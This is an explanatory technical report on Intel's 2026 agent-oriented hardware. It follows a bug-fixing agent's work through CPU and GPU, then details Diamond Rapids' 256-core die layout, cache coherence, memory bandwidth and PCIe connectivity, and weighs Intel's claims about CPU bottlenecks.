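# Intel's 2026 hardware for agentic AI: Diamond Rapids, Crescent Island and Wildcat Lake

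## What Intel announced and what AI agents ask of a computer

On 24 August 2026, Intel presented three chips, code-named Diamond Rapids, Crescent Island and Wildcat Lake, as hardware for AI agents. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, ordinary software carries the action out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. A chatbot can answer a question in one pass, but an agent may need dozens of turns to fix a bug. Much of Intel's argument concerns what a computer does between those turns.

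Intel presented the three architectures at Hot Chips, held at Stanford University, which Financial News (2026) calls a major semiconductor conference in *Intel unveils three AI-focused architectures at Hot Chips 2026*. At the conference, chip companies' own engineers explain how their products work and provide the figures.

Intel (2026) announced the three chips for different jobs. Diamond Rapids, a server processor with up to 256 cores, is for "high-performance orchestration", which means starting, feeding and coordinating everything else in the system. Crescent Island, a graphics processor (GPU) on a 350-watt card, is for inference, which means running a trained model. Wildcat Lake, which has six cores, is for cheap laptops and edge devices, which are computers located where data is produced, such as shop tills and robots.

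In August, Wildcat Lake was the only one of the three that anyone could buy in a shop, as TechRadar's *Diamonds, Crescents and Wildcats* pointed out. It had been on sale since 16 April under the name Core Series 3. At that launch Intel (2026) offered it to schools, families and small businesses as an inexpensive processor with some AI features. Intel did not mention agents then, and added that label four months later. Crescent Island was close to reaching its first customers, though accounts differ on how close. Techzine's *Intel unveils Diamond Rapids* (2026) gives the second half of 2026 for the first shipments, while Digital Citizen's *Intel Crescent Island AI GPU Packs 32 Xe3P Cores* mentions only "sampling" in that period, which usually means trial units for customers to test. Diamond Rapids was the furthest off. ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026*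 (2026) puts it in 2027, probably the second half. The date was still 2027 in November, when Roach (2026) reported on a running server in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*.

### One bug, followed through the machine

When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, a CPU and a GPU share the work. The CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, runs the operating system and nearly all ordinary programs. It has a modest number of cores, and each follows its own sequence of instructions and can switch to different instructions at any step, depending on the data. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits large, uniform work. In a server, the GPU is often on its own card, and a CPU sends it work.

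The CPU does the first step. The program that runs the agent's loop gathers the bug report and the relevant source files, then splits the text into tokens, the short pieces (a word, part of a word, a bracket) that a language model reads and writes. Five thousand lines of code come to perhaps 50,000 tokens. The GPU can't start work for this agent until the tokens arrive.

Now the GPU begins prefill, the stage in which the model reads the whole input at once. A model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that training has set and that form large tables, or matrices. Inside the model each token also becomes a list of numbers, and layer after layer multiplies that list by its matrices. To get one number of the result, the chip multiplies every number in the list by the matching weight in one row of the matrix and adds up the products:

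y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + … + W_in·x_n

Most of the arithmetic in a language model has this form, so Intel builds dedicated matrix-multiplication units into its GPUs (XMX units) and its server processors (AMX units).

For example, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with about 70 billion weights, needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. That is 140 billion operations per token, or 7 quadrillion for 50,000 tokens. A GPU that performs one quadrillion operations a second (one petaflop) takes at least seven seconds, not counting the extra work of relating the tokens to one another. Prefill uses the hardware well because the chip can apply each weight it fetches from memory to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed sets the limit. *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026), a Hot Chips talk by two of Intel's architects, describes their GPU as optimized for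 this kind of work. During prefill, the CPU has little to do for this agent and is free to work for others.

Next the model writes a command, such as one to run the project's tests. This stage, called decode, produces one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token the GPU has to fetch all the weights again, and this time it uses each of them only once. At one byte per weight, that is 70 GB per token, which takes 0.07 seconds with memory that delivers 1,000 GB a second and limits the speed to about 14 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token would take 0.00014 seconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A command of 40 tokens takes nearly three seconds on a GPU that has just read 50,000 tokens in seven. The memory and arithmetic speeds used here are round but plausible figures. In October Intel gave 1,500 GB a second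 and 1.3 petaflops for Crescent Island.

Operators partly get around this by batching. The GPU fetches the weights once and uses them to generate the next token for many users, which raises total output but doesn't speed up any one user's text. Another technique is speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses together. Mohan and Jiang present it as a way to use the arithmetic capacity that ordinary decoding leaves idle.

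Then the work moves back to the CPU. The loop program reads the command, checks that the agent has permission to run it, and starts a sandbox, an isolated environment in which faulty or malicious code can do little harm. The CPU compiles the program and runs the tests inside the sandbox. GPUs are poorly suited to this work because it involves many small, dissimilar operations, file access, constant branching, and software written for an ordinary processor. It may take a second or ten minutes, and during that time the GPU has nothing to compute for this agent.

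During prefill and decode, the model produces intermediate results for every token, called keys and values. It stores them in the KV cache because it needs them again whenever it continues the text. In Llama 3.3 70B, each token has a key and a value in each of 80 layers, and each key or value consists of 8 groups of 128 numbers. That makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128, or 163,840 numbers per token. At one byte per number, the 50,000 tokens of the bug-fixing task take up 8.2 GB, even while the agent is waiting for its tests.

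When the tests finish, the CPU sends their output to the GPU, perhaps 2,000 tokens of error messages. If the KV cache is still there, the model has to process only the new tokens, which takes about 0.3 seconds by the same estimate. If the server has discarded the cache to make room for another user, the GPU has to process all 52,000 tokens, which takes more than seven seconds. Instead of discarding the cache, the server can move it to the CPU's larger memory during the wait and bring it back afterwards. Mohan and Jiang list this kind of offloading among Crescent Island's software features. The model then writes a change to the code, the CPU saves it and runs the tests again, and the loop repeats until the tests pass or the agent stops trying.

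### Memory, number formats and silicon

Memory capacity is how much data the memory holds, in gigabytes, and bandwidth is how much it delivers each second. In the example, capacity determines whether the model fits on the card and how many agents' KV caches fit beside it. The caches for ten agents with contexts of 50,000 tokens need 82 GB, more than the model's weights. Bandwidth determines how fast the model writes, called its decode speed. According to TechRadar, decode speed "essentially determines token economics", meaning what it costs to produce text.

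Number formats affect both. A format's name gives the number of bits it uses per value, so the same 70 billion weights occupy 140 GB in FP16, 70 GB in FP8 and 35 GB in FP4. Halving the size also halves the data that decode has to move, which would raise the cap of 14 tokens a second to 28. Smaller formats are less precise, since eight bits can distinguish at most 256 values and four bits only 16. Variants such as MXFP4 recover some of the lost precision by giving each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor. FP64 is used for scientific simulation, where small rounding errors accumulate, but is unnecessary for language models.

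All of this concerns main memory, which consists of separate chips next to the processor. A CPU core that needs a value from there waits around a tenth of a microsecond, and at 3 GHz some 300 clock cycles go by in that time. Processors therefore keep recently used data in caches, small fast memories on the chip itself. These come in several levels. The largest, the last-level cache, usually serves many cores, and a core consults it before going out to main memory. Caches help the test run a great deal, because ordinary programs return to the same instructions and data over and over. They do much less for decode. Crescent Island has 32 MB of cache at its second and largest level, and 70 GB of weights would have to stream through it for every step. (The KV cache, despite its name, is a body of data that mostly sits in main memory. It is not a cache in this hardware sense.)

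A thread is one sequence of instructions. A core runs one thread at a time, or two if it has simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets the second thread use parts of the core that the first leaves idle. The second thread adds some throughput, though far less than a second core would. Core and thread counts matter for a server running many agents because the agents' sandboxes are largely independent, so sixty test runs can occupy sixty cores with little coordination.

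A die is a single piece of silicon, and the package is the housing that connects one or more dies to each other and to the circuit board. Large dies are expensive because one defect can ruin the whole piece, so chipmakers increasingly join several small ones. Diamond Rapids has 22 dies in one package. But moving data between dies generally takes longer and uses more energy than moving it within one.

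### Intel's reasoning

Intel was arguing for the CPU well before Hot Chips. On 1 June 2026 it launched Xeon 6+, a line of server processors with up to 288 of its smaller E-cores. In a statement published with the launch (Intel, 2026), Kevork Kechichian, the head of Intel's data center group, said that as AI becomes more agentic, "the constraints shift to orchestration, concurrency, and data movement". He concluded that "the CPU remains the control plane for the modern AI infrastructure". The term comes from networking, where the control plane decides where traffic goes and another part of the system carries it.

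In Kechichian's slides from the same launch, Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026), a single question to a model goes from CPU to GPU and back to CPU, with most of the time spent on the GPU. An agent instead cycles through thinking, planning, acting and reflecting. Some of these steps run on the CPU, and others can run on either processor. Agents also start other agents, which adds to the coordination. The slides assign some of the thinking to the CPU as well, with a Xeon running models of fewer than 20 billion parameters (roughly, weights) by itself and coordinating the larger ones.

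A hypothetical example shows why this could raise demand for processors. Suppose each turn of an agent takes 10 seconds of model time and then 30 seconds of tests on one core, and the GPU can serve 20 agents at once. With only 20 agents, the GPU would be idle three quarters of the time. To keep it busy, the operator needs 80 agents, of which 60 are running tests at any moment, so it also needs 60 cores. A chatbot service with the same GPU might need only a handful of cores. If the tests took one second instead of 30, the operator would need only two cores for the agents.

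Kechichian's statement combines two claims that deserve different degrees of trust. The first, that a CPU coordinates the work, is close to a truism, since a GPU on a card needs a host processor anyway, and it was equally true of chatbots. The second, that CPUs are becoming the bottleneck and buyers therefore need more or better ones, is an empirical claim. It depends on how long the tool steps take relative to the model's own, and Kechichian gives no measurement of that in the statement. The test run in the example is execution rather than control, and it may well be the larger part of the CPU's load. Intel has an obvious interest in whether CPUs are the bottleneck, because it earns far more from them than from data center GPUs.

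In the statement accompanying the August announcement, Pushkar Ranade, Intel's chief technology officer, made the broader claim that AI agents are changing the design of computers at every level, from single transistors to complete systems. Ranade said the future lies in closely combining general-purpose processors with specialized accelerators, advanced packaging and open standards for joining dies, so that systems can adapt to the work within real limits on power, cost and deployment. This is an argument for mixed systems, and a buyer could accept it and still spend most of the budget on GPUs. In *Diamond Rapids*, Krishnakanth Sistla, Intel's chief architect for Xeon performance, lists specific features meant for agents: many cores, a large cache, fast memory, fast external connections and matrix units. Apart from the matrix units, these are much the same features that a database server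 needs.

Mohan and Jiang argue that recent models hold far more weights than older ones but read fewer of them for each token, so memory capacity has become harder to provide relative to bandwidth. Llama 3.3 70B is of the older kind and uses every weight for each token. Crescent Island's choice of memory follows from that view. SiliconANGLE's *Intel introduces Xeon 6+ server processors, previews upcoming graphics cards* (2026) explains that many data center GPUs use HBM, which is fast and expensive, whereas Crescent Island uses LPDDR5X, which is most common in smartphones and is somewhat slower but uses much less power.

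## Diamond Rapids: how 256 cores are arranged and share their cache

An agent's compilers, tests and sandboxes run on CPU cores, and Diamond Rapids has up to 256 of them. The cores are spread across 16 pieces of silicon, so how long a core waits for data depends a good deal on where in the package the data is.

### From one core to 22 dies

The smallest piece, the core die, carries up to 16 cores and their level-two (L2) caches, which the cores check before the larger shared cache. Rißka's *Intel Diamond Rapids* describes the cores as arranged in a four-by-four grid. Intel stacks four core dies on a base die, which holds the shared last-level cache, and calls the stack a compute building block.

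Four of these blocks connect to two Fabric Hubs, dies that hold the memory controllers, external connections and some fixed-function accelerators. All traffic leaving a block goes through a hub. Intel calls this layout a "fan-out fabric", as the links spread outwards from the hubs.

| Unit | Cores | Last-level cache | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core die | 16 | none of its own | 1 |
| Compute building block | 4 × 16 = 64 | 320 MB | 4 core dies + 1 base die = 5 |
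| Whole processor | 4 × 64 = 256 | 4 × 320 MB = 1.28 GB | 4 × 5 + 2 hubs = 22 |

One block of Diamond Rapids has 64 cores and 320 MB of cache, or 5 MB per core. Emerald Rapids, a server processor that Intel released in late 2023, has the same totals for the entire chip, according to *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026).

The figures in the table are maximums. Sistla describes both the number of core dies on a base die and the number of blocks in a processor as scalable, so Intel can build smaller versions from the same parts. In notes on Linux support, *Add Diamond Rapids uncore support*, Intel engineer Chen writes that the processor "may have two" hub dies, so some versions may have only one. Intel originally planned for 192 cores and added the 256-core version late. HotHardware's *Intel Diamond Rapids Xeon 7 CPU Leaks With Massive 240MB L3 Cache* covers a leaked benchmark of an early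 sample with only 32 cores and 240 MB of last-level cache, or 7.5 MB per core. If the leak is genuine, Intel can omit or disable cores and still keep much of the cache.

### How a core reaches the cache beneath it

Sistla calls the connection between the cores and the cache a 3D crossbar. In a textbook crossbar, every participant has a direct link to every other, so no message has to queue at a stop along the way. The drawback is the wiring, because n cores need n(n−1)/2 links. By that formula, 64 cores would need 2,016. Wong and Patel count 6 links for four cores and 28 for eight, and they say four cores was the practical limit for most early designs.

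Diamond Rapids is therefore unlikely to have a literal all-to-all network in each block. Sistla describes the crossbar as the connection between the core dies and the base die but does not specify its internal wiring. Half a year before Hot Chips, Wong and Patel expected the base die to contain a mesh, a grid of wires along which data moves from junction to junction. Both descriptions can be right if the crossbar carries a request down to the base die and a mesh carries it sideways to the correct part of the cache.

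Leong (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids Packs 256 Cores, 16 Core Chiplets*, writes that all 64 cores in a block have "balanced and equal, ultra-low latency access" to its cache. Sistla doesn't claim that much in the slides, and on a die of this size a core directly above the data would normally get it slightly sooner than one in the far corner.

Bandwidth also matters. Clearwater Forest, the E-core processor that Intel sells as Xeon 6+, already stacks core dies on base dies. Wong and Patel put the bandwidth between the two at 35 GB a second for each cluster of four cores, which they consider relatively low. Intel has given no such figure for Diamond Rapids, so it is hard to judge how much the large cache will reduce the load on main memory.

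### Three reads, near and far

Suppose an agent's compiler is running on a core in the first block and needs a value from memory. Processors move data in 64-byte cache lines, so the core requests the whole line that contains the value. It checks its own small caches before sending the request further. Sistla names the units that then handle the request but not the exact order of their messages, so the steps below follow the usual order in processors of this kind.

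If the line is in the first block's last-level cache, the request goes down through the crossbar to the base die, which finds the line and sends the data back up. The read uses neither hub, and activity in the other three blocks doesn't slow it.

The path is longer if a core in the third block has just changed the line, because the only current copy is then in that block. The first block's caching agent, the circuit that handles traffic leaving the block, sends the request across the package to the hub responsible for that address. A circuit in the hub called the home agent looks up the address in a snoop filter, a table that records which caches have copies of which lines. The hub then forwards the request to the third block, which uses its own snoop filter to find the right core. The line travels back to the first block through the hub. Wong and Patel count two hops between dies for any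 communication between blocks, one into a hub and one out of it, so a complete read takes four hops, including the return trip.

If no cache has the line, it comes from main memory. The request goes to the hub as before, but the snoop filter has no entry for the address. The home agent then passes the request to the memory controller, which schedules the access to the memory modules. If the server encrypts its memory, an encryption engine decrypts the data on the way back. This read crosses between dies only twice, but it includes the wait for the memory chips. A read from another block may therefore be only slightly faster than a read from main memory, or even slower. Intel has not published latencies for either.

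### One cache of 1.28 GB or four of 320 MB

Sistla explains that the last-level cache (LLC) on each base die serves the cores of its own compute building block (CBB), and that 1.28 GB is the sum "across all CBBs". ServeTheHome, reporting live from the talk, and Rißka both understood it that way. Leong is less clear, referring to a "1.28GB pool" of LLC and a paragraph later to a 320 MB pool on each base die. Intel's announcement lists only "1.28 GB LLC".

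A Linux patch by an Intel engineer, Mi (2026), in *perf/x86/intel*, supports this reading. The patch helps programmers find where a slow read got its data. On Diamond Rapids, the record identifies "the specific L3 cache or memory region" involved, which suggests that the processor has more than one L3, or last-level cache. By contrast, Intel's list of performance events for Granite Rapids, the current P-core Xeon, treats the L3 as belonging to the whole processor. Diamond Rapids has four last-level caches of 320 MB, and hardware keeps their contents consistent.

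How much this matters depends on the software. A program running on a single core can fill at most 320 MB of cache, even if the rest of the processor is idle. If all 256 cores constantly read the same 300 MB table, each block keeps its own copy, and the four copies take up 1.2 GB. A 600 MB table would fit in a single 1.28 GB pool but is too large for any of the four 320 MB pools. The programmer can split the table into quarters so that each block works on its own 150 MB, an approach that works for many databases but not for many ordinary programs.

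Agents' sandboxes, the workload Intel emphasizes, share little data, so four separate caches serve them about as well as one large cache would. The separation can even help, because a program that fills the cache in one block can't push out another block's data.

The operating system can reduce the performance penalty for other software. Intel engineers have been working on Linux cache-aware scheduling, which places tasks that share data on cores with the same last-level cache, according to Phoronix's *Cache Aware Scheduling Raises Performance For Intel Xeon 6 Granite Rapids*. The Linux kernel's *sched/cache* change turns the feature on only where a NUMA node (a group of cores and memory that the system treats as close together) contains more than one last-level cache. Diamond Rapids would qualify if it presents all its cores and memory as one node.

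In tests that Intel engineers presented at the 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference, a benchmark of tasks that exchange messages ran 15% or 30% faster, depending on the type of message channel, as long as the tasks fitted on the cores of one cache. A chip simulation gained 26%. One test ran 8% slower because the scheduler had crowded too many tasks together. The test machine had two processors with a cache each, so a badly placed task had to fetch data from the other socket. The gains on Diamond Rapids will probably be smaller, because data travels a shorter distance between two blocks in the same package.

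### Keeping the copies consistent

When several caches can hold the same line, the hardware has to prevent a core from reading an outdated copy, which is called cache coherence. Suppose two programs share a counter that stands at 5. Core A in the first block and core B in the third have both read it, so each block has a copy. If core A then adds one but changes only its own copy to 6, core B could go on reading 5 indefinitely.

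Coherent processors avoid this by allowing a line to have many readers or a single writer at any moment, but not both. Before core A can write, its block requests sole ownership of the line from the hub. The home agent finds in the snoop filter that the third block has a copy and sends that block an order to discard it. Core A writes 6 only after the third block has confirmed. When core B next reads the counter, it finds no copy nearby, so the request takes the long route through the hub and returns with 6.

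A message that checks or cancels copies in another cache is called a snoop. Without a record of the copies, the hub would have to snoop every block on every such request, and with 256 cores those messages would take up much of the links' capacity. The snoop filter keeps that record, so the hub snoops only the blocks listed as having a copy. Each hub also has up to 16 MB of cache for data arriving from external devices such as network cards and GPUs, with its own filter, so a core that reads newly arrived data doesn't get an old version.

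### Moving the directory out of main memory

Earlier Xeons kept part of this record, called directory state, in main memory. The memory modules stored a note with each line's data on whether another processor in the server might have a copy. If none did, there was no need to send a snoop message to check. Intel's descriptions of the Granite Rapids performance counters, in a copy hosted by the Yocto Project, include one for requests that could skip the snoop after checking the "multi-socket cacheline Directory state".

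Keeping the note in memory made error correction weaker than the memory modules allowed. Server memory modules store extra bits alongside the data, called an error-correcting code (ECC), which the memory controller uses to detect and repair faults. Directory state took up space that the code could have used. Keeping the note in memory also added delay. The processor might have to read main memory to find out whether a snoop was necessary, even if the line itself was in a cache, and it had to write the note back even if nothing else had changed.

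Diamond Rapids keeps the record in the snoop filters on the hubs. The memory modules then hold only data and error-correcting code, which is why Sistla lists "full ECC protection" as a result of the move. The lookup happens on the die without waiting for memory, which shortens the reads that depend on it and cuts coherence traffic. The reasoning is sound, but Sistla gives no figures for any of these gains.

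The on-die table also has drawbacks, because it takes up silicon and has a fixed size. The directory in memory had an entry for every line, however much memory the server had. One processor's last-level caches hold 20 million lines (1.28 GB divided by 64 bytes), so a table that tracked each line separately would need at least 20 million entries, and more with a second processor. When such a table is full, the hardware usually frees an entry by making the caches discard the line it tracked, even if a core is still using that line. How often this would happen on Diamond Rapids depends on the size of the filters, which Intel has not disclosed.

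### From ring to mesh to hub

Until now, Intel had tried to make a Xeon's last-level cache behave like a single unit, and it changed how it connected the cores each time the wiring could no longer handle their number. Wong and Patel describe these changes. In 2010, Nehalem-EX had eight cores on a ring that moved data one stop per clock cycle. By 2015, Broadwell had 24 cores on two rings joined by switches. In tests of a mode that treated such rings as two separate processors, access within a ring took less than 50 nanoseconds and access to the other ring took more than 100.

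In 2017, Intel replaced the rings with a mesh, which gave data many possible paths and connected 28 cores on the Skylake generation. Sapphire Rapids, in 2023, extended one mesh across four dies to reach 60 cores, and the average latency between cores rose from Skylake's 47 nanoseconds to 59. Granite Rapids has a grid of 10 by 19 junctions on five dies, with up to 128 usable cores, and each of its compute dies has its own memory controllers. Clearwater Forest put the memory controllers in the base dies, as Rißka points out, and Diamond Rapids moves them to the hubs. Wong and Patel suspect that a still larger mesh was too difficult to build.

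AMD adopted a central hub in 2019. Its Rome processors have eight core dies around one die for memory and external connections, and groups of cores exchange data only through that die. ServeTheHome and Rißka note that Diamond Rapids resembles this design. The resemblance is a little awkward for Intel, which in 2017 mocked AMD's first multi-die server processor as four desktop dies glued together.

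The two companies' current designs still differ in how many cores and how much cache they group together. Wong and Patel describe AMD's Venice as having eight dies, each with 32 cores and 128 MB of last-level cache, while Intel's Diamond Rapids has four blocks, each with 64 cores and 320 MB. A program that needs 64 cores to itself fits in one Diamond Rapids block but needs two Venice dies. A program that runs 64 threads can stay on one Venice die, because AMD's cores run two threads each (ServeTheHome gives 512 threads for the 256-core version). Venice also has two central dies, and a request for memory on the far side needs an extra hop between them. According to Wong and Patel, Intel avoids this by connecting every block to both hubs in Diamond Rapids.

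### Whether the hubs slow things down

Wong and Patel expect the latency between blocks to be "appreciably worse" than in earlier Xeons, because the cores are now on four separate stacks and Intel has replaced the dense silicon bridges between dies with longer copper lines in the package substrate. A reader of ServeTheHome's report called the copper links a step backward and the pair of hubs an afterthought. Each base die probably links to both hubs, as Wong and Patel described before the talk and Leong described after it. The reader instead took Intel's diagrams to mean that both of a block's links run to the nearest hub, which would force requests for memory attached to the other hub to cross from hub to hub.

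Intel came closest to an answer in June, when it confirmed the first details of Diamond Rapids. Wccftech reported then that the design has "uniform memory latency". This is an advantage over the older layout, in which a core could reach memory attached to its own die faster than memory attached to another, and careful programmers had to keep track of where memory was attached. But uniform latency is not necessarily low. A core in Granite Rapids could read nearby memory without leaving its die, whereas every memory read in Diamond Rapids crosses the substrate. The claim also doesn't address Wong and Patel's objection, which is about traffic between blocks. Intel has given no figure for that traffic.

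For memory reads, the large caches should absorb much of the penalty. Suppose a hit in the local cache takes 30 nanoseconds, a trip to memory takes 120, and the new links add 20 to that trip (these numbers are hypothetical). If the cache serves 90% of requests, the average wait rises only from 39 to 41 nanoseconds. If it serves 60%, the average rises from 66 to 74.

A larger cache doesn't help when cores in different blocks keep changing the same data, like the counter that cores A and B share, because every change of ownership has to cross the package. This could slow databases with heavily contested records, but it should hardly affect independent sandboxes.

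### Power domains and the undisclosed core

A processor's power use rises with its clock frequency and roughly with the square of its voltage, so lowering both wherever there is little work saves energy. Diamond Rapids can set them separately for the cores, the rest of each compute building block, memory and external connections. For example, the memory side can slow down while the cores run tests from their caches. Intel has also added an idle state in which a core saves power but keeps the contents of its L2 cache. In deep sleep states, a core normally loses that data and has to fetch it again after waking. The leaked sample had 64 MB of L2 for its 32 cores, or 2 MB per core, which is about 33,000 cache lines to reload. The new idle state may suit agents, whose sandboxes often sit idle while the model writes its next command.

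The core is the largest gap in what Intel has disclosed. It is called Panther Cove, and Luck's change to Linux's list of processor models, *x86/cpu*, links that name to Diamond Rapids. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' comes with up to 256 P-cores* noted in August that Intel had left the core's design out of the Hot Chips talk, and Rißka found no official figures for L2 size, clock speed or power consumption. The leaked sample ran at 1.1 GHz, but early test chips often run slowly, so the finished product should be much faster.

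Wong and Patel expect the cores to come in pairs that share an L2 cache, which would halve the number of connections to the network below. Intel's Linux code is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Chen (2025), in *perf/x86/intel/cstate*, lists a sleep state for a "module", a level between the single core and the whole package, but doesn't specify how many cores a module contains. HotHardware, like Wong and Patel, reports that each core runs only one thread.

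How much work each core does per clock cycle is still unknown, so the count of 256 can't be used to estimate performance. The figure didn't emerge at the SC26 supercomputing conference in November, where Roach found Diamond Rapids at two partners' stands but Intel itself didn't show the chip. As of early December, Intel appears to have published no detailed description of Panther Cove.

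## Diamond Rapids: memory, connections and AI instructions

A cache mostly helps with data that the cores use more than once. All other data reaches them from the memory modules through the two Fabric Hubs. According to Sistla, this path can carry up to 1.6 TB per second.

### Memory bandwidth, in total and per core

Diamond Rapids has 16 memory channels, separate sets of wires that each lead to their own modules. At best, each channel makes 12,800 million transfers a second (MT/s), and each transfer carries 8 bytes:

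16 × 12,800 million × 8 bytes = 1,638 GB a second

This rate requires MRDIMMs, a special kind of memory module. Ordinary DDR5 modules are limited to 8,000 MT/s, which gives 1,024 GB a second. For comparison, Intel tested a server with two 128-core Xeon 6 processors, each with 12 MRDIMMs running at 8,800 MT/s.

| Processor and modules | Channels × MT/s | Total, GB/s | Cores | Per core, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
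| Diamond Rapids, MRDIMM | 16 × 12,800 | 1,638 | 256 | 6.4 |
| Diamond Rapids, DDR5 | 16 × 8,000 | 1,024 | 256 | 4.0 |
| Xeon 6, MRDIMM | 12 × 8,800 | 845 | 128 | 6.6 |
| Xeon 6, DDR5 | 12 × 6,400 | 614 | 128 | 4.8 |

Diamond Rapids has nearly twice the memory bandwidth of Xeon 6 but also twice the cores, so each core's share is slightly smaller. With ordinary modules, the share is a sixth smaller. Intel advertises "a memory system designed to keep cores fed", and eWeek's *Intel’s 256-Core Diamond Rapids Xeon Targets AMD’s Venice in 2027* says the combination of memory and cache has the same aim. By these figures, bandwidth has only roughly kept pace with the core count, so any improvement in supplying each core with data would have to come from the cache. A 128-core version that kept all 16 memory channels would have 12.8 GB a second of bandwidth per core.

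All these numbers are theoretical peaks. Intel's own tests of Xeon 6 give some idea of what faster memory achieves in practice. Intel's Krishna reported in *Memory Bandwidth May Be the Most Overlooked AI Performance Metric* that moving from 6,400 to 8,000 MT/s, a 25% increase on paper, raised measured bandwidth by up to 20%. Programs gained much less, because extra bandwidth helps only when bandwidth was the bottleneck. According to ServeTheHome's *Intel To Add Support for Gen 2 MRDIMMs and Faster DDR5 RDIMMs*, Intel claimed an improvement of 3 to 6% across a broad range of workloads.

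Faster modules also do little to reduce latency. In the official timings that ServeTheHome lists, the delay between a read command and the first data is 13.75 nanoseconds for DDR5-3200 and 14 for DDR5-8000, although DDR5-8000 transfers data 2.5 times as fast. A compiler spends much of its time following references from one small piece of data to the next, so it probably gains little from 1.6 TB a second. On an agent server, the jobs that can use this bandwidth are searches through large document collections, data analysis, and language models that run on the CPU.

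For that last group, *Intel Says Memory Bandwidth Drives AI Performance More Than Compute* (Killian, 2026) considers Krishna's argument obvious and hard to dispute. However, his argument does not fit easily with the one for capacity that Intel's GPU architects made a month later.

### How an MRDIMM reaches 12,800 MT/s

The memory chips on a server module usually form two groups, called ranks. On an ordinary module, the processor can read from only one rank at a time. An MRDIMM has additional buffer chips that read both ranks in parallel, as Intel explained when it introduced the first MRDIMMs in 2024. The buffers then send the two results down the channel in turn, at twice the speed of the memory chips, so chips that run at 6,400 MT/s deliver data at 12,800 MT/s.

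The first generation reached 8,800 MT/s, which implies chips running at 4,400. This explains why Intel could write in the same article that the bandwidth had doubled (relative to the module's own chips) and that it had risen by almost 40% (relative to the fastest ordinary modules of the time).

MRDIMMs fit the usual connector and need no software changes, but the processor has to support them. Intel cites independent tests in which a Xeon 6 server with MRDIMMs finished jobs up to 33% faster than an otherwise identical server with ordinary modules. That speedup is close to the full gain in peak bandwidth, so the best result probably came from a program that did little except move data.

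The buffers add to the cost. Rambus, which sells these chips, lists one clock driver and ten data buffers for each 12,800 MT/s module on its product page, *DDR5 Multiplexed Registering Clock Driver (MRCD) and Multiplexed Data Buffer (MDB)*. An ordinary server module has a clock driver but no data buffers.

The price of the memory chips probably matters more. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the type of memory in these modules, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. That implies an average price about 4.5 times as high as the year before.

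The memory shortage looks unlikely to ease before Diamond Rapids goes on sale. Swain (2026) reports in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* that Micron expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and has already committed more than three quarters of its 2027 output. Han (2026) found in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that price growth had slowed sharply by late October, but Han's industry sources still expected the largest producers to supply 30 to 50% less memory until well into 2027.

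Diamond Rapids needs second-generation MRDIMMs to reach its top memory speed. ServeTheHome examined some of these modules at the Computex trade show in June. As of April, the standards body JEDEC had published a specification for the data buffers but was still working on the one for the complete module. Micron has listed its first-generation modules as end-of-life. From early 2027, Intel's current Xeon 6900P processors will also accept the second-generation modules, but only at 8,800 MT/s. That should give memory makers a larger market.

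A server full of sandboxes may run out of memory capacity before it runs out of bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Intel jumps to HBM4 with Jaguar Shores, 2nd Gen MRDIMMs* reports that SK hynix plans 64 GB and 128 GB modules for Diamond Rapids. Sixteen of the smaller modules hold 1 TB, or 4 GB per core, and a sandbox that compiles a large project can need more than that. The larger ones would provide 8 GB per core, but Swain cites the research firm TrendForce, which found that cloud providers had switched some servers from 96 GB and 128 GB modules to 32 GB and 64 GB ones. Putting two modules on each channel can also add capacity, but it reduces speed. On Xeon 6, it lowers the limit for ordinary modules to 5,200 MT/s.

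### 128 lanes and what they carry

GPUs, network cards and solid-state drives connect to the hubs through PCIe lanes. A lane is a set of wires that carries data in both directions at once. Under version 6.0 of the standard it moves 64 gigabits, or 8 GB, a second each way. Diamond Rapids has 128 such lanes:

128 × 8 GB = 1,024 GB a second each way, or 2,048 GB a second in both directions together

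This is Sistla's figure of up to 2 TB a second, part of which is taken up by headers and error correction. It exceeds the memory's 1.6 TB a second, which already counts reads and writes together, so memory would be the bottleneck if every lane ran at full speed to and from main memory. The hubs' own caches can reduce the load on memory when a core picks up newly arrived data quickly.

The lanes are twice as fast as those of the current generation. Intel (2026) lists 128 lanes of PCIe 5.0 in slides for the workstation version of Xeon 6. Intel presents fast connections as a feature for agents, and they might help move KV caches between the GPU and main memory. The bug-fixing agent's cache takes up 8.2 GB. A card with 16 lanes could move it in 0.13 seconds over PCIe 5.0, or in 0.06 seconds over PCIe 6.0 if the card supports it. Recomputing the cache would take the GPU seven seconds or more.

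The older link would be fast enough even with many agents. If 80 agents share the GPU and each takes 40 seconds per turn, two caches leave the card and two return every second, or about 16 GB a second each way. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link can carry 64 GB a second each way. The faster lanes should matter more for network traffic and for groups of GPUs that exchange data through the processor.

Each hub divides its 64 lanes into four groups of 16. A server maker can use a group for PCIe, for memory expansion over the CXL standard, or for UPI, Intel's link to another processor. Sistla also mentions "some combinations" within a group. Eight slower PCIe 4.0 lanes are available for the server's own infrastructure, usually for parts such as a boot drive and a management chip.

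A Diamond Rapids server with two processors has to use some of these lanes for UPI, which lets a program on one processor read memory attached to the other. If each processor uses two groups for UPI, 96 lanes remain on each and the server has 192 for devices. With three groups it has 160, and with four it has 128, the same as a server with a single processor. Sistla doesn't specify how many links a typical server will use.

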